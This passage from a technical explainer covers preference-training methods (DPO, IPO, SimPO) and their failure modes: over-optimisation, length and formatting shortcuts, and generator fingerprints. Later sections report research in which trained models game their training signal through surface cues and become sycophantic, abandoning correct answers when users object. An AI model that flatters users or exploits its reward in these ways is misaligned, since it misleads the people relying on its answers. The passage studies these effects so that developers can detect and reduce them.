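With beta at 0.1, IPO's target for h is 5, which means the chosen answer has become about 148 times as likely relative to the rejected one as it was before training. IPO stops widening the gap at that point and reverses if h goes higher, while DPO would still be widening it with about three-quarters of its initial force.

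Every pair has the same target, whether one answer is far better or the two are nearly equal. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this weakens the signal from clear-cut pairs and exaggerates the signal from close ones. The target can also be too low to correct the student's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a student can reach zero loss on a pair and still rank it wrongly. For example, if the reference model made the rejected answer 3,000 times as likely as the chosen one, a target that divides this ratio by 148 still leaves the rejected answer about 20 times as likely.

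IPO also solves only part of the original problem. It limits how far the ratio between two answers' probabilities can change, but as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes, it doesn't keep either probability near its starting value. Both can fall together, which is why IPO failed along with the others in the experiment with sequences of choices.

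Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' evidence that IPO does better than DPO comes only from a few illustrative examples. The Reddit summaries are stronger evidence that IPO reduces over-optimisation, but they don't show that it is the better choice for a chat model. In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025), Mistral 7B won 9.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO and 5.0% after IPO, adjusted for length. IPO also scored lower on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Yang and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own, so they had no particular reason to favour DPO over IPO. A loss that keeps the student closer to its starting point may also lose some of the improvement, especially in runs that would have stopped before the peak anyway.

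### A stronger penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty itself is too weak. DPO's implicit reward is beta × log z, where z is the student's probability of an answer divided by the reference model's. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, replaces log z with z + log z and caps the margin.

Because z grows much faster than its logarithm, a small increase in probability now produces a large increase in implicit reward. If beta is 0.1 and the margin has to grow by 1 through the chosen answer alone, DPO makes that answer about 22,000 times as likely, and the new method makes it 8.8 times as likely. The change has much less effect on answers that lose probability, because z + log z is almost the same as log z when z is close to 0. The student can therefore still widen the margin by making rejected answers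 extremely unlikely.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four possible answers. Two are so rare that no pair in the data contains either. One is excellent and the other is useless, and the student incorrectly predicts which is which. The table applies their formulas with beta at 0.1.

| Answer | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference model | DPO | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
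| Common and decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Rare and useless | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Rare and excellent | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Common and useless | 0 | 0 | 40% | under 0.1% | 1.6% |

The average true reward is 0.30 before training, 0.03 after DPO and 0.36 after the chi-squared method. The student makes the same mistake in both cases, but the chi-squared method's stronger penalty limits how much probability it can give to an answer that the reference model rarely gave. A larger beta would also have protected the DPO student, but the student would then have learned less from the comparisons it did have. Huang and colleagues prove that in examples of this kind, no single value of beta gives DPO a comparable balance between protection and learning.

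### Ignoring pairs the student has left behind

Nguyen and colleagues keep the DPO loss but use importance sampling to weight each pair's contribution. The weight is the product of the chosen and rejected answers' z values, up to a cap. If the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one, the weight is e^−1, or 0.37. If they are −10 and −40, the weight is e^−50, and the pair has practically no further effect on training.

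The weights were originally meant to estimate the loss on answers from the current student. In practice, they also phase out training automatically. As training lowers the probability of the answers in the data, the weights shrink, and so do the updates. Unlike early stopping by a developer, this happens separately for each pair.

The method assumes that the reference model wrote the answers, which is not true of UltraFeedback or most other sets of judged answers. Probability ratios for whole answers also easily become extreme, since a 3% increase in each token's probability makes a 300-token answer thousands of times more likely. The cap prevents huge weights but doesn't help pairs whose weights have fallen to zero.

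Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on summarisation for two epochs and used a gold reward model as the judge. With beta at 0.01, DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. Importance sampling kept improving or stayed level, with a much smaller KL divergence. The chi-squared method also avoided the decline.

The advantage was smaller with more ordinary settings. The next table shows results for the same model after one epoch with beta at 0.05. The first column gives the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, for students trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. The other two columns give test results for students trained on UltraFeedback.

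| Method | Anthropic dialogues | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| Chi-squared | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| Importance sampling | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

Importance sampling beat DPO by 2.9 points on the dialogues, much more than the variation between three random seeds, but only slightly on MT-Bench. The chi-squared method did worse than DPO on two of the three tests. These methods seem most useful when beta is far too low or nobody can check the student during training. A developer who can compare checkpoints may get most of the benefit by choosing a better one.

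### Why Zephyr improved for three epochs

The results for Zephyr-7B seem to contradict this. Tunstall and colleagues found that after one epoch of DPO, the student ranked its training pairs almost perfectly, which normally indicates severe overfitting. They kept training, and the best model, which they published, had one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. It won 90.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, 4.5 points more than the version with one epoch of DPO. When they gave the student more than one epoch of SFT first, longer DPO training made it worse.

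A student reaches perfect accuracy on the training pairs when it ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one in every pair. In the Reddit experiments, accuracy on these pairs predicted neither higher nor lower quality, so a perfect score is little cause for alarm.

The number of epochs is also a poor measure of how far a student has moved. Zephyr's batches had 32 pairs, so its three epochs took about 6,000 updates, compared with about 720 for a full run on the Reddit summaries at the same peak learning rate of 5 × 10^−7. Zephyr was not ruined, so the number of updates is not decisive. Beta also matters, because DPO's push on a pair fades as the pair's margin grows. At a margin of 5, the push is about 75 times weaker than at the start. With beta at 0.1, as in Zephyr, a pair reaches that margin when h is 50. With beta at 0.01, h has to reach 500, so the pair keeps pushing the student for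 much longer. The runs that peaked after a quarter of an epoch were the ones with low beta.

The starting model and the task may matter too. Mistral 7B is a much stronger model than Pythia, and UltraFeedback covers a wide range of prompts, while the Reddit pairs train only summarization. Pipano and colleagues also trained on Reddit summaries, and they saw a decline over four passes even with a strong student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This suggests that a narrow dataset may contribute more to the decline than a weak student does, but no experiment here varies the two separately.

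A less comfortable explanation is that GPT-4 was both Zephyr's teacher and its judge. Tunstall and colleagues may therefore have been measuring something close to the gold-model experiments' proxy score, which keeps rising after true quality has peaked. For the Reddit summaries, the preference labels came from human raters and GPT-4 Turbo was only the judge, so a student couldn't do well just by learning the judge's preferences.

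The shared judge can't fully explain the result, since the same GPT-4 detected a decline in students that had more SFT. Tunstall and colleagues don't explain that decline. Repeated SFT may have made the student assign very high probability to the style of its GPT-3.5 training data, so that it had to change more to fit answers from other models. I would treat the three-epoch result as evidence that a well-restrained 7-billion-parameter student can train for several epochs without losing quality, but not as a reason to use three by default. An easy way to test whether the shared judge affected the result would be to have a different judge compare the one-epoch and three-epoch models.

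### Choosing the settings

The learning rate for DPO is usually far below the rate for SFT. Zephyr's peak rate was 2 × 10^−5 for SFT and 5 × 10^−7 for DPO, 40 times lower. The Reddit experiments used the same DPO rate at all three sizes. A rate of 5 × 10^−7 is a reasonable starting point for full training of a student with 1 to 8 billion parameters, though it isn't tuned for any particular student.

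Recent values of beta are close to Zephyr's 0.1. In 2026, Viano and colleagues used 0.1 in their main experiments on students of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter student with a beta of 0.05 and one epoch, which they describe as standard for training on fixed pairs. The Reddit results suggest starting at the higher end of this range for a student of about 1 billion parameters, because a student that small drifts further at the same beta. Some variants of the loss need a much larger beta because they divide an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, which makes the margin for 300-token answers about 300 times smaller.

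One epoch is the safer default. If that isn't enough, adding new pairs will probably help more than training for more epochs on the old ones. When Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models on 2,000 comparisons, four epochs were no better than one, but a single epoch on 8,000 comparisons was much better. That experiment used very little data and no DPO, so it is only suggestive.

New answers may help more than new prompts. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, and retraining the reward model on new answers in each round, would add b × d × log k to the final score. With b at 0.5 and a divergence of 16 (d = 4), two rounds would add about 1.4 to the 1.23 in the first table. They didn't test this calculation, which assumes that every round starts a new curve with the same constants.

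Beta, the learning rate and the number of updates all affect how far the student moves from its starting point, so changing several at once makes the results hard to interpret. A practical approach is to fix the learning rate, try two or three values of beta, and save a checkpoint at least every tenth of an epoch. Saving one only every quarter of an epoch would have been too infrequent for the low-beta runs, which were at or past their best by the first quarter.

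At each checkpoint, the student can answer a few hundred prompts that aren't in the training data. The developer can use the answers to estimate the KL divergence, have a judge that didn't label the training pairs score their quality, and plot quality against divergence. With 256 prompts, checkpoints whose win rates differ by 3 or 4 points may be equally good, and even with 1,000 the standard error of a win rate is about 1.6 points.

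Checkpoint scores are noisy, so picking the highest of many favours lucky checkpoints. If several score within the margin of error of the top one, the earliest is usually the best choice, because it has moved least from the reference model and had the least time to develop faults the judge can't detect. Its score still needs confirming on new prompts. If the best checkpoint comes early in a run, it is also worth training again with a learning rate that decays to zero at that point, because updates were still large when the checkpoint was saved.

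## Length, style and other shortcuts

Preference training can teach a student any feature that separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones, including features unrelated to quality. Geng and colleagues showed an extreme case in a toy experiment with bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer before they trained it on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two. Afterwards it wrote 81.1 per answer, turning almost every word into a heading.

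| Training | Headings in the training answers | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 chosen, 2 rejected | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 chosen, 3 rejected | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 chosen, 3 rejected | 6.1 |

When the examples had two or three headings, SFT moved the student towards them, but when they had nine, it overshot. DPO moved the student in the direction of the difference between the two answers, and far beyond both. When both answers had three headings, almost nothing changed, so the difference must have caused the effect. Delta learning relies on a student going beyond the answers in its data, but this is a problem when the answers differ only in style.

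### How a shortcut enters the loss

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified student whose log-probability for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, minus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels when DPO compares two answers. With only two features, accuracy and headings, the reward margin is

m = beta × (a × difference in accuracy + b × difference in headings)

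where a and b are the changes that training has made to the two weights. People may care only about accuracy, but the loss falls whichever term grows. In the experiment with bold headings, the chosen answer always had one more heading, so training could lower the loss by raising b. A positive b makes the student prefer four headings to three and 80 to 79, because a single weight can't express a preference that stops at three.

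*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), drawing on an analysis by Moya and colleagues, describes two ways b can move away from zero. One is an average difference in style. If the chosen answer has one more heading than the rejected one in 60% of pairs and one fewer in 40%, the average difference is 0.2 headings, and b rises from the first training step.

A correlation between style and quality can also teach the student a style preference, even when chosen and rejected answers have the same style on average. Suppose that in half of the pairs the chosen answer is far more accurate than the rejected one and has one more heading, while in the other half it is slightly more accurate and has one fewer. The first training step leaves the student's weight on headings unchanged. But the student soon ranks the first half correctly, so the DPO gradient from those pairs shrinks. Most of the remaining gradient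 comes from pairs whose chosen answer has fewer headings, and the student learns to avoid headings. Balancing a feature across the dataset is therefore useful but doesn't guarantee that the student will learn no preference for or against it.

### Why the answers get longer

Length is the most studied shortcut. Chosen answers tend to be longer because judges rate long answers higher and larger models write more, but also because longer answers often contain more useful information.

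A small length difference in the preference data can make a student's answers much longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia student on two datasets with human labels. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogues, and 37.9 and 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. After DPO, the student's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, and they were longest when beta was low.

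Part of the reason is that an answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a longer answer has more terms. Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training makes every token in both answers 1% more likely. The log-ratio rises by about 3 for the chosen answer and 1 for the rejected one. With beta at 0.1, the margin grows by about 0.2, although the student has learned nothing about which answer is better.

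*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) split UltraFeedback into pairs with a longer chosen answer and pairs with a shorter one. Training on each part gave very different results, with the longer-chosen part producing results similar to those from the whole dataset. The whole dataset gave the best average score, which the paper attributes to the restraining effect of the pairs with shorter chosen answers. A developer who discards those pairs as probable labelling errors may therefore make the length problem worse.

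Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured how much of DPO's implicit reward comes down to length. They had Pythia students answer new prompts and then fitted a straight line to the results:

log-ratio = gamma × number of tokens + error

The R² of this fit is the share of the variation in the log-ratio that length accounts for. It was much higher for the smallest student, and higher when a student had moved only a little from its reference model. This is compatible with the finding that answers get longer as beta falls and the student moves further, because R² measures length's share of the change rather than the size of the change. A student that has changed little may have learned mostly about length, and may learn other features as it moves further. The researchers hypothesise that a student with little capacity, or little room to move, relies on the simplest features available.

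### Correcting for length in the loss

Park and colleagues add a term to DPO that depends on the two answers' lengths:

−log sigmoid(m + alpha × (tokens in chosen − tokens in rejected))

With alpha at 0.01 and a chosen answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is 1, and DPO's initial gradient weight on that pair falls from 0.50 to 0.27 times beta. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73 times beta. The student therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer won.

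The length correction kept the Pythia student's answers close in length to the SFT model's. At the same beta, it made no statistically significant difference to win rates, even though the judge, GPT-4, favours long answers. A higher beta also shortens answers, so Park and colleagues compared corrected and uncorrected students whose answers had the same average length. The corrected student's win rate was nearly 20% higher on the dialogues and nearly 15% higher on the summaries. Correcting for length directly therefore worked better than shortening answers with a high beta.

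Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation, however. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues applied the same correction to a 2.8-billion-parameter student, its win rate still rose and then fell as training moved it away from the reference model, and the fall may have been worse than without the correction. Length can't have been the only feature the student was exploiting.

Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer:

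−log sigmoid(beta × (chosen log-ratio / chosen tokens − rejected log-ratio / rejected tokens))

If every token in both answers becomes 1% more likely, both average log-probabilities rise by about 0.01 and the margin stays the same. Beta is typically 5 or 10, to make up for the smaller margins. Dividing by length removes the arithmetic advantage of long answers but not the correlation between length and the preference label. If the chosen answers are usually longer than the rejected ones, the student can still learn to stop later.

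*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes changing how the extra tokens of a longer answer count towards its probability. It reports answers 10% to 40% shorter than those from existing methods, along with better performance, especially in reasoning.

### SimPO

SimPO also averages over tokens but drops the reference model altogether. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define the loss as

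−log sigmoid(beta × (average log P of chosen − average log P of rejected) − gamma)

P is the probability the student assigns to a token, and gamma is the margin by which the chosen answer should outscore the rejected one. They recommend a beta of 2 to 2.5 and a gamma of 0.5 to 1.5.

Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens with a typical probability of 0.80, and the rejected one has 100 tokens with a typical probability of 0.75. Their total log-probabilities are about −67 and −29, so the rejected answer scores much higher by that measure. A loss based on totals would push the student to raise the probability of the long answer until it made up the difference. The averages per token are −0.22 and −0.29, so the chosen answer already scores slightly higher by SimPO's measure. With beta at 2.5 and gamma at 0.5, the loss is 0.88, and it falls to 0.69 when the difference between the averages reaches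 0.2.

DPO's reference model offsets much of this problem, since it also gives long answers low total probabilities. SimPO has no reference model, so it depends heavily on the averaging. Meng and colleagues tested this with two versions of Mistral 7B, one trained with SFT on public dialogues and the other a ready-made chat model. The table gives their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral 7B after public SFT | Mistral 7B chat model |
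|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with Park and colleagues' length term | 17.4% | 27.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with gamma at 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without averaging | 11.9% | 19.1% |

Without averaging, SimPO scored below DPO and produced long, repetitive answers. Meng and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability, which was 0.82 without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. A high correlation means that the student tends to assign a higher probability per token to longer answers, and repeated text is very predictable.

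SimPO's advantage over DPO doesn't seem to come from shorter answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama student, the average lengths of the two methods' answers differed by less than 1%. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, SimPO and DPO tied for both versions of Mistral, though the researchers consider that test too small to distinguish methods well. They tuned every method they compared, which makes the AlpacaEval gains more credible, but all their students had at least 7 billion parameters.

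Dropping the reference model cuts training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10%, but as with ORPO, nothing explicitly keeps the student close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with well-tuned settings but warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the answers get worse. Gamma needs tuning for a similar reason. As they increased it, the student ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell.

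### Olmo 3's length filter

Olmo 3 corrected for length in the data, without changing the loss. The chosen answer was more than 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of its size-based pairs, and more than 538 tokens longer in a fifth of its judged pairs. It capped the difference at 100 tokens only for chat and multi-turn conversations, because longer answers can help with reasoning.

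The filter made the student's answers much shorter. It also lowered scores at the DPO stage, particularly on mathematics tests such as MATH and AIME, where longer solutions tend to do better. The developers accepted the lower scores because people in their informal tests almost always preferred the model with shorter, more direct answers.

During reinforcement learning, the next stage, the filtered model overtook the unfiltered one, which had started with higher scores. The filtered model also trained more steadily, while the unfiltered one tended to become unstable or decline earlier. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the developers suggest this happened because answers were limited to 8,000 tokens, and a concise model can fit more useful work into that space. This is a conjecture and might not hold with a higher limit. Still, a developer who chose between the two DPO models by benchmark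 average would have picked the worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

### When fixing one shortcut strengthens another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that a length correction can succeed at its own task and still make the student worse. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning against an 8-billion-parameter reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

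reward − lambda × tokens / 100

The experiment set the length penalty's weight, lambda, to 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the student also expressed more confidence and answered fewer factual questions correctly when it had to write the answer itself. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. With lambda at 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes, not reinforcement learning in general. One plausible reason for the added confidence is that dropping caveats is an easy way to save tokens.

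Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of comparisons can't reveal this kind of substitution, however good the comparisons are, because the new fault appears in answers the student writes after training, which the set doesn't contain. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases of this kind and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it elsewhere. Their experiment used reinforcement learning, but the theory covers DPO too. After a length correction, it makes sense to check the student's new answers for overconfidence and other features the correction didn't target.

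### The generator's fingerprint

Size-based pairs also contain a shortcut, since any habit that distinguishes the two models predicts the label. Curci and colleagues calculate how well such habits predict it.

Take a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Let p_c be the share of the larger model's answers that have it and p_r the share of the smaller model's. Now suppose someone has to guess which answer in each pair is the chosen one, and can see only this feature. If one answer has the feature and the other doesn't, they pick the one that has it, and otherwise they toss a coin. If the two models write independently, the guess is right with probability

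p_c × (1 − p_r) + ½ × [p_c × p_r + (1 − p_c) × (1 − p_r)]

The first term covers pairs in which only the chosen answer has the feature, and the second covers ties. Multiplying this out gives

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (p_c − p_r)

If the smaller model shows the feature more often, the guesser should pick the answer without it. The general formula is therefore

accuracy = ½ + ½ × |p_c − p_r|

For example, suppose the larger model's answer is always the chosen one, and that the larger model uses lists in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%. Someone could then label 80% of pairs correctly without reading the answers, by picking the one with a list and guessing when both or neither have one. Only the chosen answer has a list in 64% of pairs, and guessing correctly labels half of the 32% where both or neither have one, which adds 16%. This matches ½ + ½ × 0.6, where 0.6 is the difference between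 the two models' rates of using lists.

Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because the gap between the two models' habits stays the same. An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. Suppose the larger model uses lists in 90% of mathematics answers and 10% of chat answers, and the smaller model does the opposite. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the use of lists doesn't predict the label overall. But a student can tell mathematics from chat, and within each subject the presence or absence of a list predicts the label 90% of the time.

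Using answers from several models weakens the shortcut if each model's answers are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected. Suppose one model uses lists in 80% of its answers and another in 20%. If each wins half of their comparisons, lists no longer predict which answer is chosen. If the first wins 70%, picking the answer with a list, and guessing when both or neither has one, is right 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% of the time. Some of the shortcut remains whenever better models share a habit, such as writing longer answers.

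### What single pairs did to small students

To test the effect of the fingerprint, Curci and colleagues kept the prompts from the judged preference data for OLMo 2 1B and replaced the answers with ones from five size-based pairs of models. They trained all the models with length-normalised DPO. The table shows average changes in benchmark scores, in percentage points, over four tests for OLMo 2 1B and seven for the others.

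| Student | Judged answers from many models | Average of five single pairs | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +4.80 | −0.14 | – |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The judged data worked better for every student, and none of the five pairs raised the 1-billion-parameter student's average by more than 0.67 points. Training on single pairs was also more fragile. A learning rate of 10^−6 often caused severe damage, and the best results frequently came at 10^−7.

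During training, students ranked the single pairs correctly more often than the judged pairs, with a gap in reward accuracy of about 27%. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking because the better ranking brought no matching gain on benchmarks. Their evidence is weakened by the fact that a large gap in ability between two generators also makes the labels more consistent, and so easier to learn without reward hacking. But if that were the whole explanation, the students should have improved more on the benchmarks.

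Length was an obvious shortcut in some of the data. The chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs from the Qwen3 models and 87% of pairs from the Gemma 2 models, compared with 55% of the judged pairs. In the two sets from OLMo 2 models, the chosen answer was longer in only 48% and 44% of pairs, yet the 1-billion-parameter student got slightly worse on both, so something other than length must have caused the decline.

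The researchers therefore looked at formatting. They trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers to school mathematics problems using 11 features, such as bold text, numbered lists and the symbols around the final answer. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one, which is 50% for guessing. The AUROC was 83% on one of the OLMo 2 pairs and 100% on another pair, which they picked to show how extreme the problem can get.

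This shows that the shortcut was available, but not that the students used it. A direct test would remove the features from the answers and train again. Curci and colleagues considered that impractical for such a varied dataset, so they increased the number of generators. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and drew the two answers for each prompt from different tiers, with the higher tier's answer as the chosen one. For the three students between 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, this closed 16% to 39% of the gap between single pairs and judged data, but Mistral 7B didn't benefit. The quality gap within pairs also changed, so diversity may not explain the whole improvement.

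### Why size-based pairs worked elsewhere

These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments, in which size-based pairs worked as well as judged data for students of 7 and 8 billion parameters. But the students, prompts and training settings all differed, so neither set of results refutes the other.

The Olmo 3 developers used answers from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, one of the five pairs that Curci and colleagues also tested, so the two results can be compared with the generators held constant. Training on these answers raised an early 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 from 51.9 to 57.6 on nine benchmarks, about the same as the best judged data (57.4). It raised OLMo 2 1B by only 0.67 points on a different set of tests. The fingerprint was presumably similar in both cases, but it did not stop the larger student from learning something useful.

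Part of the larger student's gain may still have come from style. AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model picks the better answer, accounted for 44% of the total gain. The average over the other eight tests rose by 3.6 points, so style can't explain all of it. The score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, fell from 83.2 to 78.6. IFEval also showed the largest gap between the two kinds of data for the 1-billion-parameter student, which gained 7.8 points from judged data but lost 0.3 from single pairs. Many of IFEval's instructions concern format, so a student that has learned another model's formatting habits could well do worse on it.

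In the regression on length, the weakest Pythia model relied most on a simple feature, which suggests why small students would suffer more. But size isn't the only factor, since Qwen1.5 7B lost 3.0 points when trained on pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B but gained 1.1 when trained on judged data. Training 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter students from the same family on identical pairs would help separate the effect of size from other factors.

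Until someone does that, training on size-based pairs alone is a riskier choice below about 4 billion parameters. Combining them with judged pairs may be safer. The early version of Olmo 3 scored 60.4 with the combination, well above its score with either source alone, and its IFEval score returned to 83.0.

### Pairs from mixed sources in safety training

A fingerprint can do more harm in safety training, where the intended lesson is subtle. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained students of 7 and 8 billion parameters on pairs meant to teach safe behaviour. When a stronger model wrote the chosen answers and the student wrote the rejected ones, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of answer apart almost perfectly. These students behaved less safely than students trained on pairs of their own answers,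 ranked by a reward model, which suggests that they had learned surface cues. Scores on general benchmarks hardly differed, so they would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers matched the answers for length and relevance to the prompt, and cleaned up their formatting. None of these changes made much difference, so the student models were probably using cues that the researchers hadn't checked.

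Curci and colleagues recommend using more generators, while the safest students in this study came from just one. The fingerprint formula reconciles the two. If one model writes both answers, p_c and p_r are equal before ranking, and an answer's source can't predict its label. If many models write answers and any of them can win, the source is a weak predictor. Both studies got their worst results when the chosen and rejected answers always came from different sources. Wang, Chen and colleagues found the safest behaviour when the classifier could separate the answers moderately well, so very similar answers aren't ideal either.

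### Checking a dataset for shortcuts

Before training, a developer can look for shortcuts with a short script that counts how often the chosen answer is longer or has more headings, lists or bold text. A small classifier trained only on these features then shows how well they jointly predict the label. The developer should run it separately for mathematics, code and chat, because opposite patterns can cancel out when the data is combined.

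A result well above 50% means that the student could lower its loss substantially without learning anything about quality. This isn't always a fault, since a complete answer may need more words than an incomplete one. Capping the difference in length, adding generators or drawing both answers from the same model would each weaken the shortcut. As the safety experiments show, a clean result rules out only shortcuts based on the features in the script.

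## Sycophancy and other traits passed on by the data

Preference training can also pass on behaviour that no answer in the dataset displays, so a script can't find it in the data the way it can count headings. The clearest example is sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects to it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, a Stanford-led study from August 2026, traced a large increase in this behaviour to the DPO stage of Olmo 3 7B.

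### Correct answers abandoned under pressure

The researchers tested each model in two-turn conversations. The model answered a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, then answered again after the user objected. The researchers used 1,000 questions and 11 objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to the claim that a textbook disagrees. All 49 models in the study had answered these questions correctly, so any changed answer was wrong.

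When its correct answers were challenged, Olmo 3 7B abandoned 12% of them after SFT and 32% after DPO. The reinforcement learning that followed left the rate about the same. One objection never changed an answer, while the most effective one succeeded 65% of the time before DPO and 92% afterwards.

The preference data contains no conversations like these. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn, and a search of those found 11 in which the user raised a factual correction. In all 11, the chosen and rejected answers both did what the user asked and differed only in quality.

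Most of the increase came from the size-based pairs, in which Qwen3 32B's answers were chosen and Qwen3 0.6B's were rejected. Training on these alone gave a rate of 35% (38.1% in the paper's appendix), while training on the judged pairs alone gave 21%. When the researchers reversed the labels on the size-based pairs, the rate dropped to 0.6%, far below the student's starting rate. As in the Llama experiment with swapped labels, only the direction of the comparison had changed. Reversing the labels is not a remedy, however, since it also cut the student's MMLU score from 56% to 39%. This was partly because many of the student's answers ran out of space before naming an option.

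### Why the ratio between the generators matters

On the same test, Qwen3 32B abandons 13.6% of its correct answers and Qwen3 0.6B only 0.6%. The researchers suspected that the student was learning this difference. To check, they had nine models from three families answer the prompts from the size-based pairs, and trained 15 more students on different pairings of these answers. They predicted how often each student would abandon correct answers from the logarithm of the ratio between the chosen generator's rate and the rejected generator's.

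The logarithm follows from the form of DPO's implicit reward. Suppose model C writes every chosen answer and model R every rejected one. Given two answers y and z, the probability that C wrote y and R wrote z is

C(y) × R(z) / (C(y) × R(z) + C(z) × R(y)) = sigmoid(log(C(y) / R(y)) − log(C(z) / R(z)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log(C / R) as the reward, so the student fits the labels best when its implicit reward for an answer equals that log ratio. An answer that C writes 22 times as often as R earns a reward of about 3.1, even if C rarely writes it. The generators' rates of giving in are a rough proxy for these probabilities.

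The table shows seven of the pairings. The student's rate before DPO was 12.5%.

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Generators' own rates | Log of the ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 13.6% and 0.6% | +3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 0.6B | 5.3% and 0.6% | +2.2 | 36.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4% and 27.1% | +0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1% and 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
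| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% and 44.9% | −0.6 | 5.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | 5.3% and 6.7% | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | 6.7% and 5.3% | +0.2 | 6.6% |

In the first row, the student gave in almost three times as often as the more sycophantic of its two generators. It overshot in the same way as the student that learned to write bold headings. OLMo 2 7B gives in more than any other generator, but using its answers as the preferred ones had a modest effect because the model whose answers were rejected also gives in often. Across all the pairings, the log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

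The last two rows don't fit the sycophancy explanation. Qwen3 14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3 4B, yet preferring its answers doubled the student's rate. This result is consistent with an effect of generator size. Based on figures in the appendix, the log-ratio of the generators' sizes accounts for about 80% of the variation, at least as much as the log-ratio of their rates of giving in. The OLMo 2 rows favour sycophancy as the explanation, because the smaller model gives in more often and preferring its answers raised the student's rate. But the study can't fully separate the effects of size and sycophancy, because most of its larger generators also give in more often.

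If size does matter, it may be because larger models respond better to the user's latest message. Several of the objections are also instructions, such as "Correct yourself immediately", and a student that learns to follow instructions more readily might follow those too.

### What changed the effect and what didn't

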